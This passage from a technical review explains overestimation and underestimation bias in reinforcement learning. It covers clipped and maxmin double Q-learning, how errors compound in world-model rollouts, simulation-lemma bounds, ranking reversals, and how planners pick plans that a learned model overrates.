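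Clipped double Q-learning is common in robotics, where actions are continuous and a program can't list them all to find the maximum. A separate policy, the actor, proposes an action, and two value functions, the critics, estimate its value. Both critics are trained on the same target, which uses the lower of their two estimates. Taking the minimum biases the target downward. If the two critics had independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the actor's choice did not depend on them, the lower estimate would be too low by $0.56\sigma$ on average. In practice the actor learns to choose actions that the critics rate highly, which creates an upward bias that counteracts the downward one. Randomized Ensembled Double Q-learning extends the idea to a larger set of critics.

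Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, made the size of the downward correction adjustable. Their target uses $\max_{a'} \min_i Q_i(s',a')$, so each action gets the lowest of its $N$ estimates before the program takes the maximum over actions. They derived a formula for the bias when $M$ actions tie and every estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Evaluating it gives the following biases in units of $\gamma\tau$:

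| Number of estimates $N$ | Two actions | Ten actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Q-learning) | +0.33 | +0.82 |
| 2 | −0.07 | +0.46 |
| 4 | −0.42 | −0.00 |

Four estimates remove almost all the bias with ten actions but produce a large underestimate with two actions, so no single $N$ is right for every state, and the best $N$ depends on the problem. The formula also assumes the same error range for every $N$, but splitting a fixed amount of data among more estimates makes each one noisier.

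### What underestimation costs

*ADDQ* (2025) notes that Double Q-learning and its actor-critic variants reduce overestimation but sometimes underestimate. An estimate that is too low can keep a program from trying a good action and discovering the mistake. Lan and colleagues showed both effects by adapting the textbook example. When going left led to actions with an average reward of −0.1, Double Q-learning reached the best policy fastest. When they changed the average to +0.1, making left the better choice, Q-learning was fastest and Double Q-learning settled on a worse policy.

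Ren and colleagues found that underestimation can also sustain itself. Their example has two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In state $s_1$, every action gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent there, so the state is worth 100. In $s_0$, one action gives 1.1 and leaves the agent in $s_0$, so repeating it forever is worth 110. The other action gives 1 and moves the agent to $s_1$, for a total value of 100. Every backup adds a random error between −1 and 1 to each estimate. The correct values of the two actions differ by 10, so errors of this size should not matter.

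They do matter while the estimate for $s_0$ is still low. If the estimate is 100.162, the target for staying is $1.1 + 0.99 \times 100.162 = 100.26$, compared with 100 for leaving. The noise is larger than this gap, so the program picks the better action only 62.2% of the time. On average, a double estimator values this mixture of choices at $0.622 \times 100.26 + 0.378 \times 100 = 100.162$, the same as the current estimate. Ren and colleagues call such a value an approximate fixed point, because one more backup leaves it unchanged on average.

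| Estimated value of $s_0$ | Chance of picking the better action |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110.0 | 100% |

The middle value is a tipping point. In the same calculation, estimates slightly below it drift down towards 100.162 on average, while those above it climb to 110. A program that starts with low estimates can therefore stall near the lowest fixed point. The noise may eventually push it past the tipping point, which is why Ren and colleagues compare these fixed points to the saddle points that slow down other kinds of optimisation. They found the same problem in clipped double Q-learning with a slightly modified example. Their remedy adds a second value estimate as a lower bound on the target.

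Going back to a single maximum would not help in this example. The two equal actions in $s_1$ would inflate the value of $s_1$ to about 133.3, and the value of $s_0$ would settle at about 133.5. The program would then choose the better action only about 60% of the time and would have no fixed point at the correct policy.

Each table in Double Q-learning learns from only half the experience, and Weng and colleagues found that the algorithm starts more slowly than Q-learning at the same learning rate. They proved that doubling its learning rate and averaging the two tables gives the same long-run mean-squared error as Q-learning, provided that both algorithms converge and there is a single best policy. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, this version found a good policy after an average of 488 episodes, compared with 645 for Q-learning. The proof covers tables and linear approximations,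 but not neural networks.

### Training two estimates in a deep network

The older copy in Double DQN is a poor substitute for an independent estimate because it shares most of the current network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) instead trains two value functions, each supplying values for the other's targets. In the main version, the two functions are separate output layers on one shared network. They learn from different random batches of the same stored experience. Both update every eight steps, whereas Double DQN updates its one function every four.

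Nagarajan and colleagues compared the methods on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and outperformed it in 47. The researchers also tested versions in which the two functions shared fewer layers. The score gains below are based on the average over the middle half of all runs, with scores scaled relative to human and random play.

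| Layers that the two functions share | Score gain over Double DQN | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| All but the output layer | 31% | Highest of the three |
| Only the image-processing layers | 32% | Intermediate, often negative |
| None | 23% | Lowest, often negative |

More independence reduced overestimation, as the theory predicts, but the version with fully separate networks scored lowest of the three. On a subset of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also gave each function its own store of experience. This reduced overestimation again, but scores dropped substantially when the networks were fully separate. Sharing layers and data probably helps each function learn useful features, and past some point this improves scores more than removing the remaining bias would.

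The less frequent updates could have explained the lower overestimation, since they gave errors fewer chances to compound. To check this, the researchers doubled the update rate on the 11 games. Overestimation stayed below that of Double DQN, although scores fell. The method needs a list of discrete actions, so it does not transfer directly to robots with continuous controls.

### Averaging the best candidates

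Most of these methods aim to reduce bias, but an unbiased estimate can still be far off if it is noisy. *HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2025) aims to reduce the mean-squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. Its estimator computes a confidence range for each option's average and uses the option whose range has the highest lower end as a reference. It then collects every option whose average lies above that lower end, leaving out those with much less data than the reference because their averages could be high by luck. Finally, it averages the remaining options, weighting each by its number of samples.

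When several options are nearly as good as the best, averaging their estimates cancels much of the noise. Nguyen and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, HAVER's error is no larger than if we knew in advance which option was best and used its sample average. If $K$ options tie for best and there is enough data to exclude the others, the error is smaller by a factor of about $K$. The plain maximum achieves neither guarantee.

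In a grid world with four copies of each movement action, Q-learning with HAVER reached high rewards much faster than with the plain maximum or the double estimator. Its value estimates were less accurate in the early steps, probably because the group still included poor actions. The guarantees assume that all samples for an option come independently from one fixed distribution. Q-learning breaks this assumption because its targets change with the value estimates they contain.

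## How errors accumulate over predicted trajectories

A rollout passes errors from one predicted state to the next, much as Q-learning passes them from one value estimate to another. An error in the first step therefore affects every later step and may lead the rollout into states that the training data hardly cover.

### From one wrong step to a wrong trajectory

Suppose a model predicts the position of a robot driving down a corridor, and all its training data come from runs close to the centre line. Near that line, the model misplaces the robot by 1 mm per step. Further out, it has less data, so each step adds the 1 mm plus a tenth of the existing gap between the predicted and true positions. The gap reaches 16 mm after 10 steps and 1.16 m after 50. With the same 1 mm error everywhere, it would be at most 50 mm after 50 steps.

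In general, if each step multiplies the existing error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$\text{error after } H \text{ steps} \;\le\; \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same growth rate, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics, which limits how much the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step. The error bound grows exponentially when $L$ is above 1, as it is for the robot in the corridor ($L = 1.1$). When $L = 0.9$, the bound never exceeds $10\varepsilon$, however long the rollout.

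Measured error growth varies between models. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared four world models on simulated physics tasks. MoSim had fairly low error over short rollouts, but its error then grew exponentially. Error grew much more slowly in the other three, possibly because they gradually lost information about the starting state and relied on the general dynamics they had learned. On a task with a spinning object, error decreased over time, probably because the object came to rest.

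A policy that reacts to the state can make the drift worse, because it chooses different actions in the predicted state than it would in the real one. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) bounds the resulting error in the return for deterministic dynamics, provided that $\gamma L_f(1 + L_\pi) < 1$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and $L_\pi$ measures how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the product $L_f(1 + L_\pi)$ has to stay below about 1.01, so the bound covers only systems that barely amplify errors.

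Drift can also begin with the plan. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a bound with one term for the model's error on recorded data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma turns errors in single predictions into a limit on the error in a policy's value. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published the original version in 2002. Assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that the model's reward is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_R$, and that its next-state probabilities are never wrong by more than $\delta$ in total variation. This last quantity is the share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If $\hat V_\pi$ is the value that policy $\pi$ would have if the model were the real world, then in every state

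$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The proof looks one step ahead. Let $D$ be the largest value error in any state. The first reward contributes at most $\varepsilon_R$. The misplaced probability $\delta$ can change the expected value of the next state by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, since all values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. From the next state onward, the remaining error is again at most $D$. Discounting the last two gives

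$$D \;\le\; \varepsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\delta}{1-\gamma} + \gamma D$$

and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

The horizon is squared because a longer one gives the model more chances to predict a wrong state and leaves more reward to lose after each mistake. With $H$ steps and no discounting, a mistake at step $t$ can affect only the rewards after it, and adding up these effects gives $\delta H(H-1)/2$. That is $45\delta$ for 10 steps and $4{,}950\delta$ for 100. Errors in the reward model add only $\varepsilon_R H$, because they don't change which states the rollout visits. If a task gives a single reward at the end, the effect of state errors also grows at most linearly. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) bounds it by the smaller of $H\delta$ and 1.

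Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the original proof counts some mistakes twice. It lets the model misplace a further share $\delta$ of the probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 100%. They track the share that is still in the right place, which is at least $(1-\delta)^t$ after $t$ steps, and obtain a bound that no one can improve:

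$$|V_\pi(s) - \hat V_\pi(s)| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

With perfect reward predictions and $\delta = 0.01$, the two versions compare as follows.

| Discount factor | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The original bound is useless in the last row because no value can be wrong by more than 1,000. The tight bound still allows an error of 91% of the largest possible return.

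Both bounds hold for every policy, including the one the planner selects, so even heavy search cannot push overestimation above them. The planner's regret can be twice as large as these bounds, because the model may overestimate the value of the chosen policy and underestimate the value of the best one.

### Adding selection to accumulation

The simulation lemma gives a worst case. To estimate the typical overestimation from a search, we can combine error accumulation with the optimizer's curse. The derivation below assumes, for simplicity, that all plans have the same true value, there is no discounting, and each step adds an independent, normally distributed score error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$.

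Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error of one $H$-step plan has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt H$. If the planner compares $N$ fixed plans, the best of them looks too good by about

$$\sigma\sqrt{H} \times \sqrt{2\ln N} = \sigma\sqrt{2H\ln N}$$

An exhaustive search over $A$ actions per step compares $N = A^H$ plans. Since $\ln N = H\ln A$, the overestimation becomes

$$\sigma\sqrt{2H \cdot H\ln A} = H\sigma\sqrt{2\ln A}$$

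Overestimation grows with the square root of the horizon when the number of plans is fixed. Under exhaustive search it grows linearly, because the number of plans then increases exponentially with the horizon.

The second formula is an upper bound because plans that begin with the same actions share their early errors. This sharing makes little difference on long horizons. Arguin (2016), in *Extrema of log-correlated random variables*, compares $2^n$ independent sums with the $2^n$ paths of a branching tree. The largest value grows at the same linear rate in both, and only a logarithmic correction differs. For two actions and 100 steps, that difference lowers the maximum by about 4σ out of 118σ.

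A planner that builds its plan one step at a time, always taking the action with the largest error, accumulates 1.54σ of error per step on average when it has ten actions to choose from. This is a lower bound for exhaustive search, which must find a plan whose total error is at least as large.

| Horizon | Best of 1,000 fixed plans | Best of all plans, ten actions per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8σ | 15.4σ to 21.5σ |
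| 30 | 20.4σ | 46σ to 64σ |
| 100 | 37.2σ | 154σ to 215σ |

In practice, errors are rarely independent from step to step. A rollout that has drifted off course tends to stay off course, so its errors add up instead of cancelling. But overestimation can also grow more slowly than the formulas suggest. In Younger's navigation experiment, tripling the horizon from 10 to 30 steps raised overestimation by less than a fifth, whereas square-root growth would have raised it by 73%. The slow growth is probably due to the value function's error, which is present at every horizon.

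Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, prove a bound that combines the two effects for models estimated from data. With $n$ samples of each state and action, the loss from planning in the estimated model is, with probability $1-p$, at most

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{p}}$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. The first factor contains the squared horizon of the simulation lemma, and the square root of a logarithm comes from selection, as in the optimizer's curse. The number of candidates, $|\Pi|$, counts the policies that could be optimal under some transition model. It also depends on the discount factor, rising from typically one policy at $\gamma = 0$ to almost all policies as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

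Jiang and colleagues tested this on randomly generated problems with 10 states and 2 actions. As they raised the planner's discount factor, the chosen policy's score in the model kept improving, but its score in the real problem improved at first and then fell. A planner with little data therefore did better with a shorter horizon. With more data, the real score peaked at a higher discount factor.

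### A loop through one overrated transition

Errors don't cancel at all when a plan passes through the same wrong prediction again and again. If the model overrates one transition by $e$ and the plan returns to it every $k$ steps, the overestimation is

$$e\,(1 + \gamma^k + \gamma^{2k} + \dots) = \frac{e}{1-\gamma^k}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100e$ for a transition that leads straight back to itself and $25e$ for a loop of four steps.

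Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 equally good one-step loops, each with its own independent error of standard deviation σ. The largest error averages 3.24σ, so over 100 steps the chosen loop looks too good by an average of 324σ. If each plan instead had a new independent error at every step, the highest-scoring plan would look too good by only about 23σ.

A model can also overrate a transition by predicting the wrong next state. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for standing on a ledge, and the model predicts that it will stay there. In reality, it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, after which it earns nothing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the model predicts a return of 100, while the true value is 50.3. The overestimation of 49.7 equals the tight bound for $\delta = 0.01$. Lobel and Parr use a loop of this kind, with the roles of model and world exchanged, to prove that their bound can't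 be improved.

### When the model reverses a ranking

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, define exploitation by reversed rankings rather than by scores that are too high. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true transition model $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned model $T'$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

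$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

Reversals are unavoidable when the set of policies contains some policy whose action probabilities can shift slightly in any direction. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies as the real environment does and models in which every policy has the same value.

Suppose a small change to a policy raises its return in the real world and lowers it in the model. Then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the model and the real world rank in opposite orders. If no such change exists at any policy in a region, the two returns increase in exactly the same direction throughout that region. Each return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, so this agreement extends to the whole set of policies, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that the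 model and the real world must then rank all policies identically. The result still holds among policies within any fixed distance of the best one, and among nearly deterministic policies, so restricting the planner to good policies doesn't help.

The definition follows one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for reward hacking in 2022, in which two reward functions, rather than two transition models, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Every case of exploitation implies a case of reward hacking, because for any reversed pair we can define a reward function that scores each state and action by how much more often $\pi'$ visits it in the real world than $\pi$ does. That function ranks $\pi'$ above $\pi$, while the original reward function ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$.

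Changing the reward can reverse a ranking of policies that no error in the transition model can reverse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task that can start in either of two states, each with one action that earns 1 and another that earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of the states. These policies rank in the same order under every possible transition model, but changing the sign of the reward reverses that order.

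This example also shows that a guarantee for reward functions does not extend to transition models. On a finite set of policies, under mild conditions, there are always two reward functions that rank the policies differently without reversing the order of any pair, for instance because one has a tie where the other does not.

### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define a version with a tolerance. A pair of models is ε-exploitable if the real world prefers $\pi$ by more than $\varepsilon$ and the model prefers $\pi'$ by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1 and model error $\delta$, they prove that this cannot happen as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is no longer than

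$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof uses the tight simulation lemma. Such a reversal requires the model's errors on the two policies to add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one of them must exceed $\varepsilon$. The safe horizon is the longest horizon at which, by the lemma, neither error can exceed $\varepsilon$.

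With a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. Reducing the model error a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, therefore extends the effective horizon only about ninefold, from 11 to 101.

That growth is slow partly because the tolerance stays fixed while the returns get larger. If we instead tolerate reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible return, the same inequality gives a safe horizon of $1 + 0.111/\delta$, which is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 1,112 for an error of 0.0001.

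The formula's bound is exact for the worst pair of models, but the largest reversal for typical pairs can be much smaller. In a task with three states and $\gamma = 0.9$, Bhamidipaty and colleagues searched random transition models for exploitable examples. One pair with an error of $\delta = 0.64$ had a largest reversal of 4.35, compared with a bound of 8.52. Another pair had a larger error, $\delta = 0.81$, but a largest reversal of only 0.66.

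The theorems cover only finite sets of states and actions, so they don't apply directly to robots with continuous controls. The result that reversals are unavoidable doesn't establish how large or frequent they are, and a planner may never encounter the policies involved. The safe horizon depends on $\delta$, the largest error over all states and actions, so a single badly predicted transition can make it very short, even if no sensible plan goes near that transition.

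### How often rankings fail in practice

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that an arbitrarily small transition error can reverse the ranking of two actions when they are almost tied. They also show that a model can have the largest possible transition error and still give every policy its exact value, because the error may affect only irrelevant parts of the state.

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* tests how far errors shared between policies cancel when the policies are compared. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, running and walking, and ranked them using 500-step rollouts in a learned model. On the walking task, the true returns ranged from 24 to 171 and the predicted returns from 25 to 137, so the model was far off for at least some of the best policies. Yet the rank correlation between true and predicted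 returns was 0.80, so the model reversed the order of only about 10% of policy pairs. On the running task, it reversed about 2%.

Reversals on the walking task were less common between policies from the same training run (4.4%) than between policies from runs with different random seeds (19.1%). Policies from one run probably visit similar states and so share more of the model's errors. As the number of candidates on this task rose from 8 to 32, the average regret of choosing the top-ranked policy also rose, from 4.7% to 8.3% on a normalised scale. On the running task, the average regret fell as the number of candidates increased.

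Ariq and Ahmad then trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps against the fixed model. The policies' real returns dropped by an average of 22 on the running task and 29 on the walking task. Predicted returns did not rise on average, so optimising in a wrong model can damage a policy even without raising its predicted return.

World models rank robot policies correctly in some cases and incorrectly in others. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared eight policies whose success rates in a simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. Its world model ranked all eight correctly, while a fine-tuned Wan2.2 video model put several in the wrong order and underestimated the best one by 18 percentage points. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA when they generated frames with only two sampling steps, although OpenVLA did better on the real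 robot.

### Is accumulation worse for world models?

Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that theory doesn't support learned models' reputation for accumulating errors faster than model-free methods. Model-free methods learn values or policies directly from experience without predicting states. Jiang writes the simulation lemma's error bound as the largest possible return, times the effective horizon, times the average one-step error. Relative to the largest possible return, error grows linearly with the horizon, which is generally the best any method can achieve when it learns from single transitions. When popular model-free methods are used for planning, their error often grows quadratically.

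This is consistent with the squared horizon in the simulation lemma, because the largest possible return grows with the horizon. The calculation with a 10% tolerance showed the same effect.

*Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) strengthens Jiang's case. Its guarantees depend at most logarithmically on the horizon if the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1. They also require that the true dynamics be among the models the method can learn, and that the planner allow for uncertainty by planning optimistically or pessimistically.

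Jiang attributes the poor results in practice to models often learning from the wrong one-step loss. The theory requires a small error in total variation, but many models predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the real one. Suppose a ball bounces left or right with equal probability. The prediction with the lowest squared error is halfway between, where the ball never goes. Its total variation error is 1, the largest possible. The model then makes its next prediction from a state that cannot occur and does not appear in its training data. Jiang cites earlier experiments in which models of raw pixels generated such impossible states and their errors accumulated badly.

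A small squared error is enough if nearby states have similar values in the model, as they do in many linear control problems, but not for the delivery robot at the doorway, where a difference of a few centimetres determines whether it gets through or catches on the frame.

Jiang also shows that checking only predicted rewards can miss a large error. In his example, a plan consists of $H$ moves to the left or right, and only the last move affects the reward, which is 1 for left and 0 for right. The model predicts every plan's reward correctly except for the plan that goes right every time, for which it predicts 100. Its training compares predicted and actual rewards along recorded action sequences, as in the game-playing program MuZero. If the recorded moves are random and $H = 20$, each sequence has about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the error, so 10,000 sequences would almost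 certainly miss it. Training on next states would expose the error quickly, because the model relies on states that never occur. A planner that searches every sequence will choose to go right every time because the model predicts a reward of 100 for that plan. It will earn 0, although half of all plans would have earned 1.

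## How planners over action sequences pick overrated plans

There are only about a million possible sequences of 20 left-or-right moves, so a planner can check them all. But pushing a T-shaped block into place takes 25 two-dimensional actions with continuous values, so no planner can try every sequence. Most planners start with rough guesses and use the model's predictions to improve them, either by sampling new plans near the best ones found so far or by following the slope of the predicted score. Both methods can improve a plan, but they can also raise its predicted score above what the plan would actually achieve.

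### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method is the usual sampling approach. In the DINO-WM evaluation that Yin and colleagues describe, the planner minimises a predicted cost as follows:

1. Give each of the plan's 50 numbers its own normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 1 on a standardised scale.
2. Draw 300 plans from these distributions.
3. Roll each plan out in the world model and compute its predicted cost.
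4. Keep the 30 plans with the lowest predicted cost, called the elites.
5. Set the mean and standard deviation of each distribution to those of the elites.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 30 rounds and execute the final mean.

As the distributions narrow with each round, the search may settle in one region early and never sample a better plan elsewhere. It may also keep plans whose cost the model underestimates and draw the next 300 plans around them. Executing the mean of the elites gives some protection because errors specific to a single plan partly average out, but errors that affect the whole region remain.

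### Planning by gradient

A world model is usually a neural network, so a planner can calculate how the predicted cost would change if it altered any action slightly. A gradient planner starts with one or more action sequences and rolls each one out in the model. It works backwards through each rollout to find the slope of the cost with respect to every action, then shifts each action a little in the direction that lowers the cost. After repeating this a set number of times, it picks the sequence with the lowest predicted cost.

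Liu and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Write $C(a)$ for the actual cost of plan $a$ and $e(a)$ for its overestimation, so that the predicted cost is $\hat C(a) = C(a) - e(a)$. With $\nabla$ standing for the slope with respect to every action, the planner moves in the direction

$$-\nabla \hat C(a) = -\nabla C(a) + \nabla e(a)$$

The first term on the right improves the outcome, and the second increases the model's error. The planner can calculate only their sum.

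Suppose a robot chooses how hard to push a block. The actual cost of a push with force $a$ is $4 + (a-1)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 1$. The model learned from gentle pushes and underestimates the cost by $a^2/2$.

| Force | Actual cost | Predicted cost | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A gradient planner that starts at a force of 0 moves steadily towards 2, where the predicted cost is lowest. The actual outcome improves until the force reaches 1, then gets worse with each step. The final force has the same actual cost as no force.

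The slope of the predicted cost can be badly wrong even where the cost itself is almost right, so a model can be good for comparing finished plans but poor for improving them. For example, an error of $0.01\sin(200a)$ is never larger than 0.01, but its slope reaches 2. This error can't change the order of two plans whose costs differ by more than 0.02, but it could send a gradient planner in the wrong direction.

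The cross-entropy method moves in a similar direction without calculating slopes. If the predicted cost is roughly linear around the current mean, the best 30 of 300 samples lie on average about 1.75 standard deviations along the direction in which predicted cost falls fastest. That direction again combines real improvement with growing overestimation. If their slopes are equally steep and at right angles, half of the predicted improvement is real.

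### An early example in a learned video game

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave a well-known early demonstration in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They trained a world model to imitate a scene from the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs and scores one point for each time step survived. They then optimised a small policy entirely inside the model, using an evolutionary method that, like the cross-entropy method, repeatedly samples candidates and shifts towards the best ones.

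Some of the resulting policies exploited the model. In some episodes, the player moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing at all, and fireballs that had begun to form disappeared. These tricks don't work in the real game.

Raising a setting called the temperature made the model's predictions more random. Ha and Schmidhuber trained policies at five temperatures and tested each policy in the real game, where an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps.

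| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the policy survived almost every episode in the model but did no better in the real game than random play, which averaged 210. More randomness made the learned game harder to play and its flaws harder to exploit reliably. Scores in the model could not be used to choose the best temperature, because they were highest where the real scores were lowest.

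The experiment optimised one policy for the whole game, so it doesn't measure how much a planner overestimates when it searches for a new action sequence at every step. The policy also took the model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber suggest made exploits easier to find.

### Overestimation during a gradient search

In their maze experiment with the four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues also tracked how the error changed during the search. At 720 saved states, they executed the plans reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 gradient steps and compared the robot's predicted squared distance from its subgoal with the actual squared distance.

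The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, then stalled, at 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling. Over the whole search it fell by about 10, while the actual distance fell by only 1.9, so overestimation rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

Each execution started from the same saved state, so neither chance nor later replanning can explain the difference. However, the test covered only the 5 or 10 actions before the next replanning, while the planner optimised a longer plan. Some of the later gradient steps may have improved actions that were never executed.

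At the 300 states where they compared search plans with recorded actions, the researchers also checked how well the model ranked the eight plans from each source. They correlated the plans' order by predicted distance with their actual results. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 an uninformative one. Picking at random would find the best of eight plans 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Rank correlation | Best plan ranked first | Actual distance of the top-ranked plan |
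|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 |
| Recorded actions | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 |

The model ranked recorded actions usefully but ranked the plans from its own search no better than chance. Gradient search drives all eight plans to a low predicted distance, so the remaining differences in predicted distance are probably mostly error. The eight plans may also have been almost equally good, which would make them hard for any model to rank. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

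The learned proposals come from a second network that Liu and colleagues trained on recorded movements to suggest actions leading towards a given goal. These proposals were overestimated by only 1.2 on average, and the best-ranked ones also worked best. In full maze runs with three separately trained models, the original gradient planner reached the goal in 67.6% of episodes. Picking the best-scoring proposal raised this to 78.7%. Adding five gradient steps, with a penalty for moving far from the proposal, raised it to 89.1%.

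In a test on one of the models, success rose from 84.0% without gradient steps to 94.7% with two, but was only 90.7% with twenty. Trying five times as many random starting points at the lowest level of the original planner didn't help either, as average success was 70%, compared with 72% before. On tasks that this planner solved in some runs but not others, 2.3% of the subgoals in failed runs were inside walls, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

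### A lighter search with a smaller gap

*Dream-MPC* reports little overestimation with a much lighter gradient search. The planner starts from the actions a learned policy suggests, makes five slightly different versions of them and improves each with a single gradient step. With a 15-step horizon, each decision takes 75 one-step predictions, whereas an earlier gradient planner needed 120,000.

The researchers compared predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging a two-part pendulum upright and found small differences across three training runs with ten test episodes each. They suggest that the horizon was short enough for accurate predictions and that replanning at every step corrected some errors. The light search probably also helped, since five plans close to a familiar policy offer few chances to exploit the model.

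The researchers measured this gap on only one task, and they did not test whether a heavier search on the same model would widen it. In a separate test on three tasks, using another type of world model, they varied the horizon and the number of gradient steps. Increasing either one sometimes lowered the real score. They suggest model errors may be the cause, but they didn't measure overestimation in that test.

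### Telling search failures from scoring failures

A plan may fail because of the search or because of the model, and *Search or Scoring?* separates the two cases. In a search failure, the planner never tried a plan that it would have scored higher than the one it chose. In a scoring failure, the planner scored a bad plan at least as high as a working one. More search might fix a search failure, but a scoring failure calls for a better model or for plans that rely on the model less.

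To tell search failures from scoring failures, the researchers used tasks with a known solution. For PushT, a block-pushing task, they replayed 30 recorded actions in the simulator and used the final image as the goal, so those actions were certain to work. Whenever the cross-entropy planner failed, they scored the known solution with the same model the planner had used. If the model predicted a lower cost for the known solution than for every plan the planner had tried, they counted a search failure. Otherwise, they counted a scoring failure.

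They applied this test to PushT, the Wall navigation task, robot-arm tasks from the Metaworld collection, and the RoboCasa simulated kitchen.

| Task | World model | Failed episodes | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | DINO-WM | 34 of 96 | 29 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | 28 of 96 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 of 64 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 of 112 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 of 112 | 0 |
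| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 of 90 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 of 90 | 0 |

A second experiment on PushT supports this reading. On 64 development tasks, the researchers executed 900 of the 9,000 plans from each search. The planner had failed on 20 of these tasks, and even a perfect choice among the 900 plans would have solved only 3 of them. The known-solution test classified the other 17 as search failures.

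On Metaworld, the problem lay in the model's predictions rather than the cost function. The researchers computed each executed plan's cost from the predicted final image and again from the real one. They then measured AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen successful plan has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failed one. It was 0.94 with real images and 0.54 with predicted ones, where 0.5 is chance.

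The model overestimated the cost of the known solution, predicting 0.58 when the real cost was 0. It predicted a lower cost, 0.32, for the plans that the search chose, but in failed episodes the real cost was typically 2.3 times the prediction.

These labels depend on which plans are compared. In a search failure, one particular working plan scores better than the plan the search chose, but a larger search might still not find it. When the test finds a scoring failure, the search may also have missed other good plans. The test is also uneven because it compares one known solution with the lowest-cost plan among thousands of candidates, and the lowest of many noisy costs tends to be too low. A larger search can therefore turn a search failure into a scoring failure even though the model hasn't changed.

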